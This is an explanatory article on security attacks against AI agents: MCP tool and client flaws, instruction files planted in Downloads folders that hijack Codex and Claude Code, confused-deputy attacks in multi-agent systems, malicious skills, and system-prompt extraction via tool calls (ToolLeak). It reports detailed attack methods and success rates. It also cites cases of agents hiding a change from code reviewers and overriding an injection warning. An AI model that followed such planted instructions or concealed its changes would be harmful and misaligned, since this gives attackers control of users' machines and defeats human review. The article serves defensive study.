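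ToFu also missed some flaws. When the researchers turned on all 74 checks for every tool, they found 13 more real flaws, along with a great many false alarms. The count also deliberately excludes tools whose purpose is to run code. ToFu called a tool that executes AppleScript, the Mac's scripting language, more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, but another scanner rated it exploitable. Both results are reasonable, because the tool does what its description promises but would still give a stranger who could reach it control of the machine.

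How a server runs determines whether an attacker needs the model. The researchers tested servers as local programs, which an outsider usually has to reach through the user's agent, as with aws-mcp-server. They assumed that a hostile value could arrive that way and didn't test this on each server. If an operator puts the same server on a network without requiring a login, the attacker can send the value directly.

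### When the server attacks the program that connects to it

An MCP connection also carries data from the server to the user's application, called the client, so a malicious server can exploit flaws in the client. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* found confirmed flaws in servers, in clients, and in the software libraries used to build clients.

A flaw in mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514, let a malicious server run commands on a user's computer without any action by a model. Mcp-remote is a helper program that lets applications designed for local MCP servers connect to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it tells mcp-remote which web page to open in the user's browser. The security company JFrog reported in July 2025 that mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system without checking it properly. A malicious server could therefore supply an address that triggered a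 command, and the user didn't have to do anything except connect. On Windows, the attacker controlled the whole command. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16.

An attack on the client can be more valuable than one on a server, because the client often runs on a developer's computer with access to source code and cloud account keys. Checking tool calls wouldn't have helped either, because the attack happened during connection setup, before the model could call any tools.

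### Whether MCP's design is at fault

An application can connect to an MCP server over a network, or it can start the server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output. The second method is called stdio. An application that uses stdio normally reads the command that starts the server from a configuration file.

MCP's official libraries run the command they receive even if it doesn't start an MCP server, and report an error only afterwards. If an application lets an outsider influence its configuration, the outsider can run any command. In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this was a design flaw in MCP and wanted Anthropic to fix it in the libraries, so that every project built on them would benefit. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for controlling which commands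 their applications accept.

KIberblick notes that Langflow was among the products affected by OX's findings. Langflow lets users set up connections to MCP servers, and according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, weak checks on the commands and settings could let a logged-in attacker run commands on the machine hosting Langflow. This feature is harmless when people configure their own laptops, but it allows remote code execution when a shared web application offers it.

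Anthropic is right that the purpose of stdio is to start a program. A list of permitted programs in the libraries would offer limited protection, because developers usually start MCP servers with general-purpose programs such as the Python interpreter, which can run almost anything. OX has a better case on the defaults. The libraries could refuse to start local programs from a web application unless its developer had enabled this. That would protect developers who never considered the risk, though applications that need the feature would still be in danger.

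In March 2025 MCP's maintainers updated the specification with a standard way to authorise network connections, but they made it optional. Trent notes that the protocol doesn't enforce authentication, and that researchers have repeatedly found servers on the internet that let anyone use their tools, including ones that run shell commands. The number of MCP servers on the internet is uncertain. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 active ones in July 2026, but cites a May estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints.

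Requiring authentication would keep strangers out of many of these servers, although Langflow had a login and still handed out superuser tokens. It would do little about most of the flaws in ToFu's survey, because a logged-in user's agent can pass in a hostile value. MCP lets a server declare that an argument is text, but only the tool's own code can check that a file path stays inside the right folder. Ananto and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat a tool's description as a security contract and enforce it in the tool, regardless of any checks by the model or the connecting application.

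## Taking over an agent that can already run commands

A coding agent is harder to restrict than a tool that reads files, which can reject any path outside its folder. The agent's most useful tool is a shell, and developers want the agent to install packages, run tests and change settings. An attacker wants to do much the same things, and only has to influence which commands the agent runs.

The agent also has the developer's privileges, so *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends treating it as untrusted code that an adversary can steer.

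### From planted text to a running command

The attack begins when the agent reads text that the attacker has planted. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes watering hole attacks, in which an attacker leaves the text where developers' agents are likely to find it, such as in a web page, a code comment or a README (the introductory file in nearly every code repository).

The model then has to follow the text as an instruction. It may ignore a command in a web page, but coding agents also read instruction files, which they are supposed to obey. Developers use these files to record which tools a project needs and how to run its tests. OpenAI's Codex and several other agents read AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) explains that Codex loads AGENTS.md before it starts work, keeps it in force for the whole session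 and treats it as trusted. Training a model to distrust web pages does little to stop an attacker who can write to that file.

An agent can carry out an attacker's instructions with tools it is already permitted to use. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, tested Codex in the mode developers use for unattended jobs. Codex carried out the attacker's instructions in a project's AGENTS.md before turning to the user's request, and Waizman used this to extract credentials. An attacker could add such instructions to a public repository and wait for someone to run Codex there.

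Finally, the agent may change a setting that makes the effect last. Its settings can name an MCP server to start, or a hook, which is a command that runs at a certain point, such as the start of a session. These commands run without any decision by the model and remain after the user deletes the planted text.

Many agents can ask a person for approval before running a command or changing a setting, but not when they run unattended. Asking helps only if the person notices that something is wrong, and people who approve many requests a day tend to stop reading them closely.

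### The file in the Downloads folder

*Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by the security company Forever Security on 22 October 2026, reports an attack of this kind on one of its customers. A coding agent tried to install function-color, a known malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The company's software blocked the installation before any code ran. Its researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

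Nobody knows how the file got there. Weizman and Samet showed that a web page could have saved it without a click, choosing both its name and its contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites a check of their demonstration by the news site BleepingComputer, in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, although they displayed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval. Operating systems make users approve a downloaded program before it runs but have no such check for a text file.

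The planted AGENTS.md file was 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the malicious step near the end. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the length and dull tone helped the attack succeed, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there.

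The researchers ran the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex added what looked like a new MCP server to its settings, and the command to start that server installed the package. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. Because the settings apply to the whole computer, every later Codex session in any folder would run the command again.

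It is less clear what the package would have done to the customer. David says the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file started the installation with a macOS program.

For Claude Code, Weizman and Samet wrote a CLAUDE.md that described a small settings change as a connection to the company's internal gateway. Once Claude Code had saved the change, it sent its requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. The server could then reply in place of the model with commands to run. This worked about half the time. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the researchers used a subagent, a second agent started by the first, to get code to run within the same session in about a fifth of attempts.

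The change to Claude Code was narrower than the change to Codex because it affected only one folder's settings. But an attacker can use a stolen login token on another computer, so a user who finds such a file has to delete it, undo the settings changes, and replace the tokens.

The researchers tested the two products with different files that had different aims, so the success rates are not directly comparable. They did find Claude Code much harder to fool. In September 2026, Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes, so one planted file may now be able to reach both agents.

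Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. Those customers are companies, so the figure doesn't mean half of all developers do it. KIberblick also points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, according to VPNLab.io, though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Weizman and Samet wrote that neither company had anything to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. That understates the companies' responsibility, because they could break this attack either by no longer treating Downloads as a trusted folder or by preventing an agent from editing its own settings.

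### Instructions from libraries and websites

An instruction file can also come from software the developer has installed. In April 2026 NVIDIA demonstrated this with a compromised code library that checked whether Codex was running it. If so, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and omit the change from its summary for reviewers.

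OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already posed. Such a library can run code on the developer's machine without an agent, but here the agent also alters the developer's own program, which may go out to customers, and hides the change from the people who are supposed to check it.

An attacker does not always need to plant an instruction, because existing documentation may already point to a package or domain that the attacker can register. Many websites publish a file called llms.txt, which guides AI models through their documentation. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who collected 8,265 of these files and found that 120 pointed to unregistered code packages or web domains. The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded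 packages that would contact their server when run.

Within an hour, one of the packages sent a response from a computer at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more responses followed, from other large companies and from startups. The packages recorded which programs had started each installation, and those programs included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. An attacker could have registered the same names, and the websites' documentation would have sent agents to the malicious code.

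### Two studies of complete takeover

Two studies from 2025 measured how often an attacker could use text to take control of a machine. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models that were current in July of that year. They built simple LangChain agents with access to a Linux terminal and tried to make them run malware that would give an attacker remote access.

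| Attack | How the command reached the agent | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | In the user's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned document | In hidden text in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | One agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These percentages are the share of models that the researchers classed as vulnerable, meaning that at least one run succeeded. The researchers had six versions of the malicious prompt and ran each up to three times. The best single prompt for the poisoned document had a success rate of 78%. The agents that ran the malware from the document still answered the user's question correctly, so the user would have seen nothing unusual.

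The 100% result doesn't quite support Lupinacci and colleagues' conclusion that models trust other agents more than they trust people. The second agent's only job was to execute the instructions it received. Passing the command through another agent also removed the urgent demands and odd spelling that surrounded it in the other tests, and some models may have refused those earlier prompts because of the suspicious wording.

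The researchers repeated the attacks on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a more limited tool, meant to run only ping, a program that tests network connections. Direct injection and the poisoned document still worked on all three. The models passed the tool a network address with an extra command attached, and the tool ran that command as well as ping, as in the aws-mcp-server flaw. The attack through a second agent failed because that agent passed on only the address. It succeeded again when the tool gave access to a program with a built-in option for running other commands.

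These agents had short system prompts and no special protection, because the researchers wanted to test the models themselves. A commercial product might have blocked some of the attacks.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studies systems in which an orchestrator, usually an LLM, divides a task among specialised agents. One agent might read files, another browse the web and a third run code.

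One attack uses a fake error message. Suppose a user asks the system to show the contents of a file, and the file contains a false message that it can be opened only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent passes this message on as if it were a real error. To complete the user's request, the orchestrator then sends the file to the agent that runs code. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority.

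The team tested three open-source frameworks with four models. In the main experiment, the user asked the system to visit a web page that led it to download and run a malicious file. For each combination of model and orchestrator, they tried three fake errors and two versions of the user's request, ten times each. They modified the code-running agent to record an attack instead of carrying it out.

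| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

*Share of runs in which the system reached the point of running the attacker's code.*

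The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five set-ups, but its figures for individual models imply higher averages for AutoGen, between 67% and 77%. AutoGen's average success rate fell to around 20% when one web page contained both the fake error and the malicious code.

For comparison, the researchers tried older forms of indirect prompt injection, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs. They also directly asked the systems to run malicious code. GPT-4o never did, but it ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials with a fake error.

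In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce anything malicious. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious script itself, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In another run, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file, but the system then explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it. Testing each model separately would not have revealed either problem.

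### Whether newer models resist

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, none of which was released after July 2025. Anthropic, for instance, has moved from Claude 4 to Claude Fable 5.2, released on 11 November 2026 (Willison, 2026). A company therefore can't use the studies' success rates to predict how its current agent would behave.

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute published an attack by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov on some later models, running in agents that developers use to look for security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists the affected combinations as Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

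The user asks the agent to check an open-source library, and the attacker has spread misleading text through the library's files. Its README recommends an included script as a routine security check. The agent runs the script as part of the job, which starts the attacker's program on the user's computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that no warning or approval request appeared. Claude Code warns users about folders that contain certain settings files, and Anthropic had released three patches for attacks through those files in the previous six months. Neither the warning nor the patches covered this attack, because it used an ordinary README.

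This demonstrates that the attack can work, but there is no success rate to compare with the 2025 figures. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests of a related attack, in which agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

These results seem to conflict with the TicketOracle experiment, where GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack. The models and tools were different, but the attacker's request may also matter. An assistant on a concert website has no good reason to delete data because a review tells it to, whereas running a library's security script is a reasonable step for an agent checking that library's security. Better training can teach a model to reject requests that look wrong, but it is harder to train against a request that would usually be right. Fable 5.2 came out after all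 of these tests.

### What a chatbot's sandbox contains

The malware in Lupinacci and colleagues' study had the same access as an ordinary user of the machine, but chatbots that run code generally do so in a sandbox on the vendor's computers. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro examined the sandbox behind ChatGPT's data analysis feature. ChatGPT started a Docker container when a user uploaded a file or asked for something that required code. The container held a Linux system, the Python software that ran the code, a small web server for communicating with OpenAI, and the user's uploaded files.

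Park had ChatGPT write a program and leave it running in the background in the container. The program watched for uploaded Word and Excel files and could replace their links with links to phishing sites. A user who then downloaded one of the files would get the altered version. The attack did not break out of the container, and code there could not directly open files on the user's computer, but the container did not protect the documents inside it.

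ChatGPT stopped the program and reset the sandbox at the end of the session, but a session could last several hours. Park started the program by typing a request into the chat, but argues that an instruction hidden in a document could also start it. The attack could then affect every file the user uploaded during that session.

Park describes this as a possible route to lateral movement, since people email documents to colleagues and post them on shared sites. The altered links could spread that way, but the attacker would gain access to another machine or account only if someone followed a link and then gave away a password or ran something harmful. This is closer to phishing than to an intruder moving through a network.

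In June 2024, Park also found that a specially made Excel file could cause an error that the sandbox's web server didn't handle. A fix followed in December.

### Malicious extensions and skills

An attacker can also get people to install the harmful code or instructions. On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, carried a backdoored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Citing Cursor's notice, anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the backdoor affected the Windows and macOS builds of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and that only people who had installed or updated the extension from Cursor's marketplace during those hours needed to act. A member of Anthropic's staff said that the copies on the company's official channels were safe.

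An extension is a program that runs inside the editor, so the attacker didn't need prompt injection. Choosing a well-known product from a reputable company didn't protect users, because an existing installation could have received the backdoor by updating during those 11 hours.

A malicious skill can work through its instructions alone. Ido Levi's blog describes a 1 February 2026 audit of ClawdHub, a large marketplace for agent skills. Levi found nine malicious skills from a single attacker, with about 6,880 downloads in total. The attacker's instructions reached the agent in the same way as an honest developer's, so the skills did not need to exploit a software flaw. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, since one person may download several skills or never use them.

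Marketplaces can review a plugin and then pin it, recording the exact version that passed so that users don't receive a different one. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in this process. Trent reports that it affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version but never checked that the files they received matched it. An attacker could therefore run unreviewed code on a user's machine without the user clicking anything.

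## What a leaked prompt adds to an attack

A prompt leak extracts text from a model's context, unlike most of the attacks on agents so far, which insert text into it. Such leaks are common. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs, chatbots that people build on top of ChatGPT. Attackers could extract the system prompt from 92.2% of them. Akdag, in *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, describes extracting the prompt of a company's live support chatbot under a bug bounty, a programme that permits such testing. An attacker with a browser and no account could obtain the full system prompt and the descriptions of the chatbot's internal tools.

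How much this helps the attacker depends on what the developer put in the hidden context.

### Credentials, tool descriptions and rules

A leaked credential lets an attacker use a service without going through the model, if they can reach it. In one scenario in OWASP's 2025 entry, the system prompt contains the login for a tool, and an attacker who extracts the prompt uses the login for other purposes. Anyone on the internet can use a stolen key to a public cloud service, but a password for an internal database is useful only to someone who can already connect to it.

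Leaked tool descriptions show an attacker what the model can call. SecureFlag's developer guide *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who extracts the names and parameters of an application's tools. This attacker hasn't gained access to anything yet, but can now write a prompt injection that requests a particular tool with valid arguments. If a leaked prompt names the type of database behind a tool, an attacker knows what kind of SQL injection to try.

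An attacker who reads the rules in a system prompt learns which refusals to work around. If the prompt tells the model to answer any request about another user with a fixed apology, for example, the attacker can look for a request the rule doesn't cover. OWASP also gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000, which an attacker could then exceed, but only if the bank relied on the model to enforce it. If the bank's payment system checks every transaction, the attacker has learned little more than a customer could find in the terms and conditions.

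Some content belongs to more than one of these groups. For example, SecureFlag describes a support chatbot that sends customers with a certain tier code to a premium service. If the application accepts the code from anyone who types it, the code works as a password, even though the developer wrote it as part of a routing rule.

### OWASP's route from a leak to code execution

In another of OWASP's 2025 scenarios, a system prompt forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. An attacker extracts the prompt, then uses a prompt injection to bypass these instructions, which helps them carry out a remote code execution attack. OWASP doesn't name a product or a test behind the scenario.

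The scenario works only if the application can already run code. Otherwise, persuading the model to ignore the ban on running code achieves nothing. The leaked ban may reveal that the application has this ability, but an attacker could also find out by asking it to calculate something, as Liu, Deng and colleagues did in their tests of web applications. OWASP itself says attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by watching how the application responds. The leak therefore mainly saves the attacker some trial and error.

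The TicketOracle experiment gives a small hint of how much knowing a rule helps an attacker. A real attacker would have had to know or guess that the system prompt listed permitted addresses before planting a review that claimed the list had changed. That review worked only on Llama 3.3.

According to Invicti's summary, OWASP's 2026 view is that a leaked prompt amplifies other attacks, because leaked rules make prompt injection more precise and leaked tool descriptions give an attacker more ways to misuse a model that has too much power. Leaked credentials count as a disclosure of sensitive information in their own right.

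According to SecureFlag, a prompt leak is informational if the context contains no secrets and no logic that matters for security. It is critical if the context contains credentials or the application relies on the context's secrecy to enforce permissions. The attacker can then steal large amounts of data or gain higher privileges. Invicti's summary also lists remote code execution as a critical outcome. Severity depends mostly on how the developer built the application, since the same extraction technique could be harmless in one product and critical in another.

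*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) cites flaws in two real products. In Windsurf, a coding agent, attackers could use what the leaked prompt revealed to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and send out configuration files, which often contain keys. In an email assistant, crafted prompts could expose the system prompt, bypass controls and disclose data (CVE-2024-5184). Both flaws led to data leaks, not code execution. The email case also doesn't establish that reading the system prompt helped, because the crafted prompts caused both the prompt leak and the other failures.

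### Getting the prompt out through a tool call

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the whole chain in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*. They attacked six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They first extracted the agents' hidden prompts, then used what they learned to make the agents run a command. They later repeated the second step on versions from 2026.

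Developers train models to refuse when someone asks them to repeat their system prompt. The researchers found that the same models are often less careful when they fill in a tool call. If a tool requires text from the agent's own instructions, the model may supply it as readily as a city or a date, because it treats the field as one more blank to fill. The researchers named this leak ToolLeak and wrote the flow of information as

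C → args → t(args)

where C is the sensitive part of the hidden context, args are the arguments the model writes, and t is the attacker's tool, which receives them. The leak requires five conditions:

1. The sensitive text is in the model's context when it writes the arguments.
2. The attacker has got the agent to connect to their tool and controls its description.
3. At least one required field can hold useful text. A field that accepts only a number, for example, couldn't carry a system prompt.
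4. The attacker can see the arguments, for instance by running the server that receives them.
5. The agent doesn't reliably remove hidden context from the arguments before sending them.

An attacker who only wants a product's standard prompt can install the product and connect the tool to their own copy, which satisfies the second and fourth conditions.

The researchers first tested ToolLeak on simulated agents. They gave five models system prompts that had been extracted from the real products and posted in a public repository, then compared ToolLeak with nine older attacks. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, ToolLeak averaged between 0.891 and 0.958 for the six agents, and no older attack exceeded 0.691. The exact wording matched less well. On Claude Code, ToolLeak's edit distance, where 0 means identical text, was 0.647, compared with 0.655 for the best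 older attack.

They then attacked the real products in 25 combinations of agent and model. For each method they made ten attempts and kept the one that leaked the most. The vendors' prompts were mostly secret, so the researchers pooled every sentence that any method had recovered and scored each method by its share of the pool. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that ToolLeak recovered the whole prompt.

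ToolLeak had the best score on 18 of the 25 pairs. No method leaked anything from five pairs, four of which used GPT-5. Older attacks through the chat did better on the remaining two, where Cursor and Copilot ran Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### From the leaked prompt to a running command

In the second phase, the victim has connected their agent to the attacker's tool and asks for something harmless (a maze game, in the researchers' test). The tool's description gets the agent to call the tool first, and the tool's reply contains instructions to run a command that downloads and starts a script. The researchers used the leaked prompt to copy the real name of the agent's command tool and the formatting style the agent usually received. They also chose wording less likely to trigger a refusal.

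An attempt counted as successful if the agent called its command tool with the attacker's command, whether or not the script would then have worked on a particular computer.

The attack succeeded at least twice in ten attempts on each of the original 25 pairs of agent and model, which is the basis for the paper's claim of remote code execution on every tested pair. The claim doesn't hold for the newer versions, where the attack worked on seven of the 18 pairs that combined a new agent with a new model.

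| Agent | Older version, older models | Newer version, older models | Newer version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Newer version, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Newer version, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 20–100% | 30–100% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Windsurf | 50–100% | 50–100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Trae | 20–80% | – | – | 100% | 0% |
| Cursor | 40–100% | 10–20% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 60–70% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
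| Copilot | 20–100% | – | – | – | – |

*Share of attempts in which the agent called its command tool with the attacker's command. Ranges cover several models.*

The attack also worked every time on Cline with Grok 4.20 and never on Cursor with its own Composer 2 model. The researchers couldn't test a newer Copilot because GitHub had stopped accepting new individual subscribers in April 2026.

Two changes explain the drop. Newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code show the model only the names of outside tools at first, so the attacker's description doesn't reach the model. With Sonnet 4.5 running in both the old and new versions, the success rate fell from 100% to 20% on Cursor and from 70% to zero on Claude Code. Some newer models also refuse to follow the injected instructions.

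The attack never worked on Cline or Windsurf with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, even though neither agent had the redesign. These results only partly support Xie and colleagues' claim that the redesign is decisive and that agents without it remain exposed whichever model they use. The redesign matters more with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed the attacker's instructions every time in three agents and 30% of the time in Cursor.

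The older Claude Code also used a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, as a defence to check commands before running them. Haiku received only the command, without the attacker's misleading explanation, and correctly flagged it as an injection. But the warning was only advisory, and the main model, Sonnet 4.5, treated it as a false alarm and ran the command.

### How much the leak contributed

Xie and colleagues call prompt extraction a prerequisite for their two detailed case studies, on Cursor and Claude Code. But they never ran the attack without the leaked prompt, so their experiment can't show how much the prompt contributed. A direct test would run the same two-part attack with the generic phrase "the terminal" in place of the leaked tool name and without the copied formatting, then compare the success rates.

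The comparisons they did make suggest that the delivery method mattered a great deal. One version put the same content entirely in the tool's description, without using the tool's reply, and failed in every attempt on 18 of the 25 older pairs. The customisation was also light. All six agents received the same basic text, with a different tool name, some rephrasing and minor formatting changes.

The attack even worked on the five pairs from which no method had extracted a prompt. On one of them, Cursor with GPT-5, it succeeded in 90% of attempts. Leaked prompts may still have helped, because Cursor leaked its prompt when it ran other models, and those leaks would probably have given the researchers the same tool names.

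There is also some evidence that a rule can keep working after an attacker has read it. The leaked prompts showed that Cline and Trae restrict commands from outside sources, while Cursor has no comparable rule. The researchers knew the rules and worded their attack to avoid refusals, but with GPT-5 it still succeeded in only 20% of attempts on Cline and Trae, compared with 90% on Cursor. This evidence is only suggestive, because the gap was small or absent with the other models and the three products differ in other ways.

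*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) provides the closest direct measurement of how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. It found that an injection worked 4.1% more often when the attacker correctly named the user and the model, and that wrong guesses made it slightly less effective. A full list of tools could help more than those two names, but no published test seems to have measured this.

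The attacker's position matters more than these small gains. To use ToolLeak's second phase, the attacker must first get the victim to connect to a malicious tool. This is feasible. Xie and colleagues cite a survey of 67,057 MCP servers in six public registries, in which Li and Gao found that community-submitted servers received minimal vetting. Li and Gao also identified 212 servers that an attacker could hijack through their maintainers and 304 through redirection.

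An attacker who has persuaded a user to install an MCP server on the user's own computer can already run code there, and doesn't need to leak a prompt or hijack the model. The two-phase attack is useful when the malicious tool runs on a remote server and can only send text back.

Keeping the prompt secret does little to stop an attacker in either case. Every copy of a given version contains the same standard instructions, so an attacker can extract them from their own copy without accessing the victim's system. Cline is open source, so an attacker can read its instructions directly in the code. For widely available agents, a defender should assume that the attacker has read the prompt before the attack begins.

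### Whether anyone has used a credential from a prompt

The best evidence that attackers use credentials from prompts comes from decoys. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dragos put canary tokens into two million prompts. Canary tokens are decoy secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. The decoys included keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, passwords and web addresses. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent each decoy to only one AI provider, in one prompt, so any later use would identify the provider that had leaked it.

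Moore found intruders at three providers, none of which had noticed them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, dates the earliest break-in to mid-July and adds that resellers had also read prompts and passed them to other companies, even when requests carried a setting telling the provider not to keep data. In response, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its list of those that qualify for the no-retention setting.

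Together AI, which runs models for other companies, disclosed a related case on 21 November. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent published a credential in a public code repository. An intruder used the credential to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July, which contained five of the researchers' decoys. The intruder then tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

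So attackers do search prompts for credentials and try them. But these intruders stole prompts that companies had stored or passed along, rather than getting a model to reveal its hidden context as in OWASP's scenario, and the decoys gave access to nothing of value. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker who extracted a working credential from a system prompt by questioning the model and used it to break into another system. Such a case could easily go unreported, since a company that finds a stolen key in use may never learn where the attacker got it.

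Credentials can also leak alongside a prompt that doesn't contain them. The security company SRLabs found a server that responded to a malformed request with a debugging page showing both the system prompt and an administrator's username and password. The password came from the server's environment variables, so keeping secrets out of the prompt would not have protected it.

### The prompts in McKinsey's Lilli

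In March 2026, the security company CodeWall's report *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* drew attention to system prompts as a target. It describes how CodeWall's autonomous agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. Of these endpoints, 22 required no login, and one of them recorded users' searches in a database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into the SQL query, which allowed SQL injection. CodeWall says its agent could read and write the whole production database within two hours.

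The database held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall also reports finding 95 configurations, which included the system prompts and covered 12 types of model. The agent hadn't needed the prompts to get in. D'Angelo makes the same point in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* and classes the incident as an ordinary application flaw that happened to reach an AI system.

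The write access is more relevant to prompt security because Lilli kept its system prompts in the same database, so an attacker could have changed them with a single query. CodeWall suggests that someone could have altered the advice consultants received, removed safety rules, or made Lilli slip confidential data into its answers. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at Dream11, who considered the writable prompts the overlooked danger. An attacker who can rewrite the system prompt doesn't need prompt injection, because the model receives their text as the developer's instructions.

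CodeWall didn't claim to have changed any prompts or run code on Lilli's servers. It notified McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day. According to D'Angelo, McKinsey said an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. That is compatible with CodeWall's account of what its agent could have read, but outsiders can't check the details because CodeWall didn't publish the exact requests. CodeWall sells automated attack testing and ended its report by inviting customers.

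### Keeping prompts secret or watching for probing

OWASP's 2026 edition extends its advice about secrecy to cover all hidden context, not just the system prompt: none of it should be treated as a secret. The application can hold a tool's key and attach it after the model has written the tool call, so the key never enters the context. Ordinary code can enforce a transaction limit or check a customer's tier. Tool descriptions are harder to remove because the model needs them to make a valid call. SecureFlag recommends showing the model only the tools and parameters that a task requires, and leaving permissions and roles out of their descriptions.

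Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, argues that defenders should also watch for attackers who are still exploring an assistant. Meiri leads a research group at Akamai, which studied more than 170 assistants in real use. An assistant that refused a direct request for sensitive information might still reveal its tools, connections and limits. Each question could look innocent, but the answers together could help an attacker plan a precise attack. Meiri calls early detection of this probing critical and announces that Akamai's Firewall for AI will soon include a detector for it. Akamai therefore has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Meiri gives no figures for how many attacks the detector catches or how often it flags ordinary users.

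The two positions are partly compatible. SecureFlag, which follows OWASP's advice closely, also recommends logging and rate-limiting attempts to extract hidden context. The positions differ on how much security should depend on detecting the attacker. If a prompt contains a working key, a single undetected question is enough to expose it.

Defenders are likely to miss some of the questions attackers use to extract a prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes that some extraction attacks succeed in a single message, and that attackers who use several can change the wording each time. Honest users also ask an assistant what it can do, so an attacker's question can look ordinary. Xie and colleagues ran ToolLeak's tool description through two detectors, one for unnatural text and one that Meta trained to recognise prompt injection, and both classified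 it as normal.

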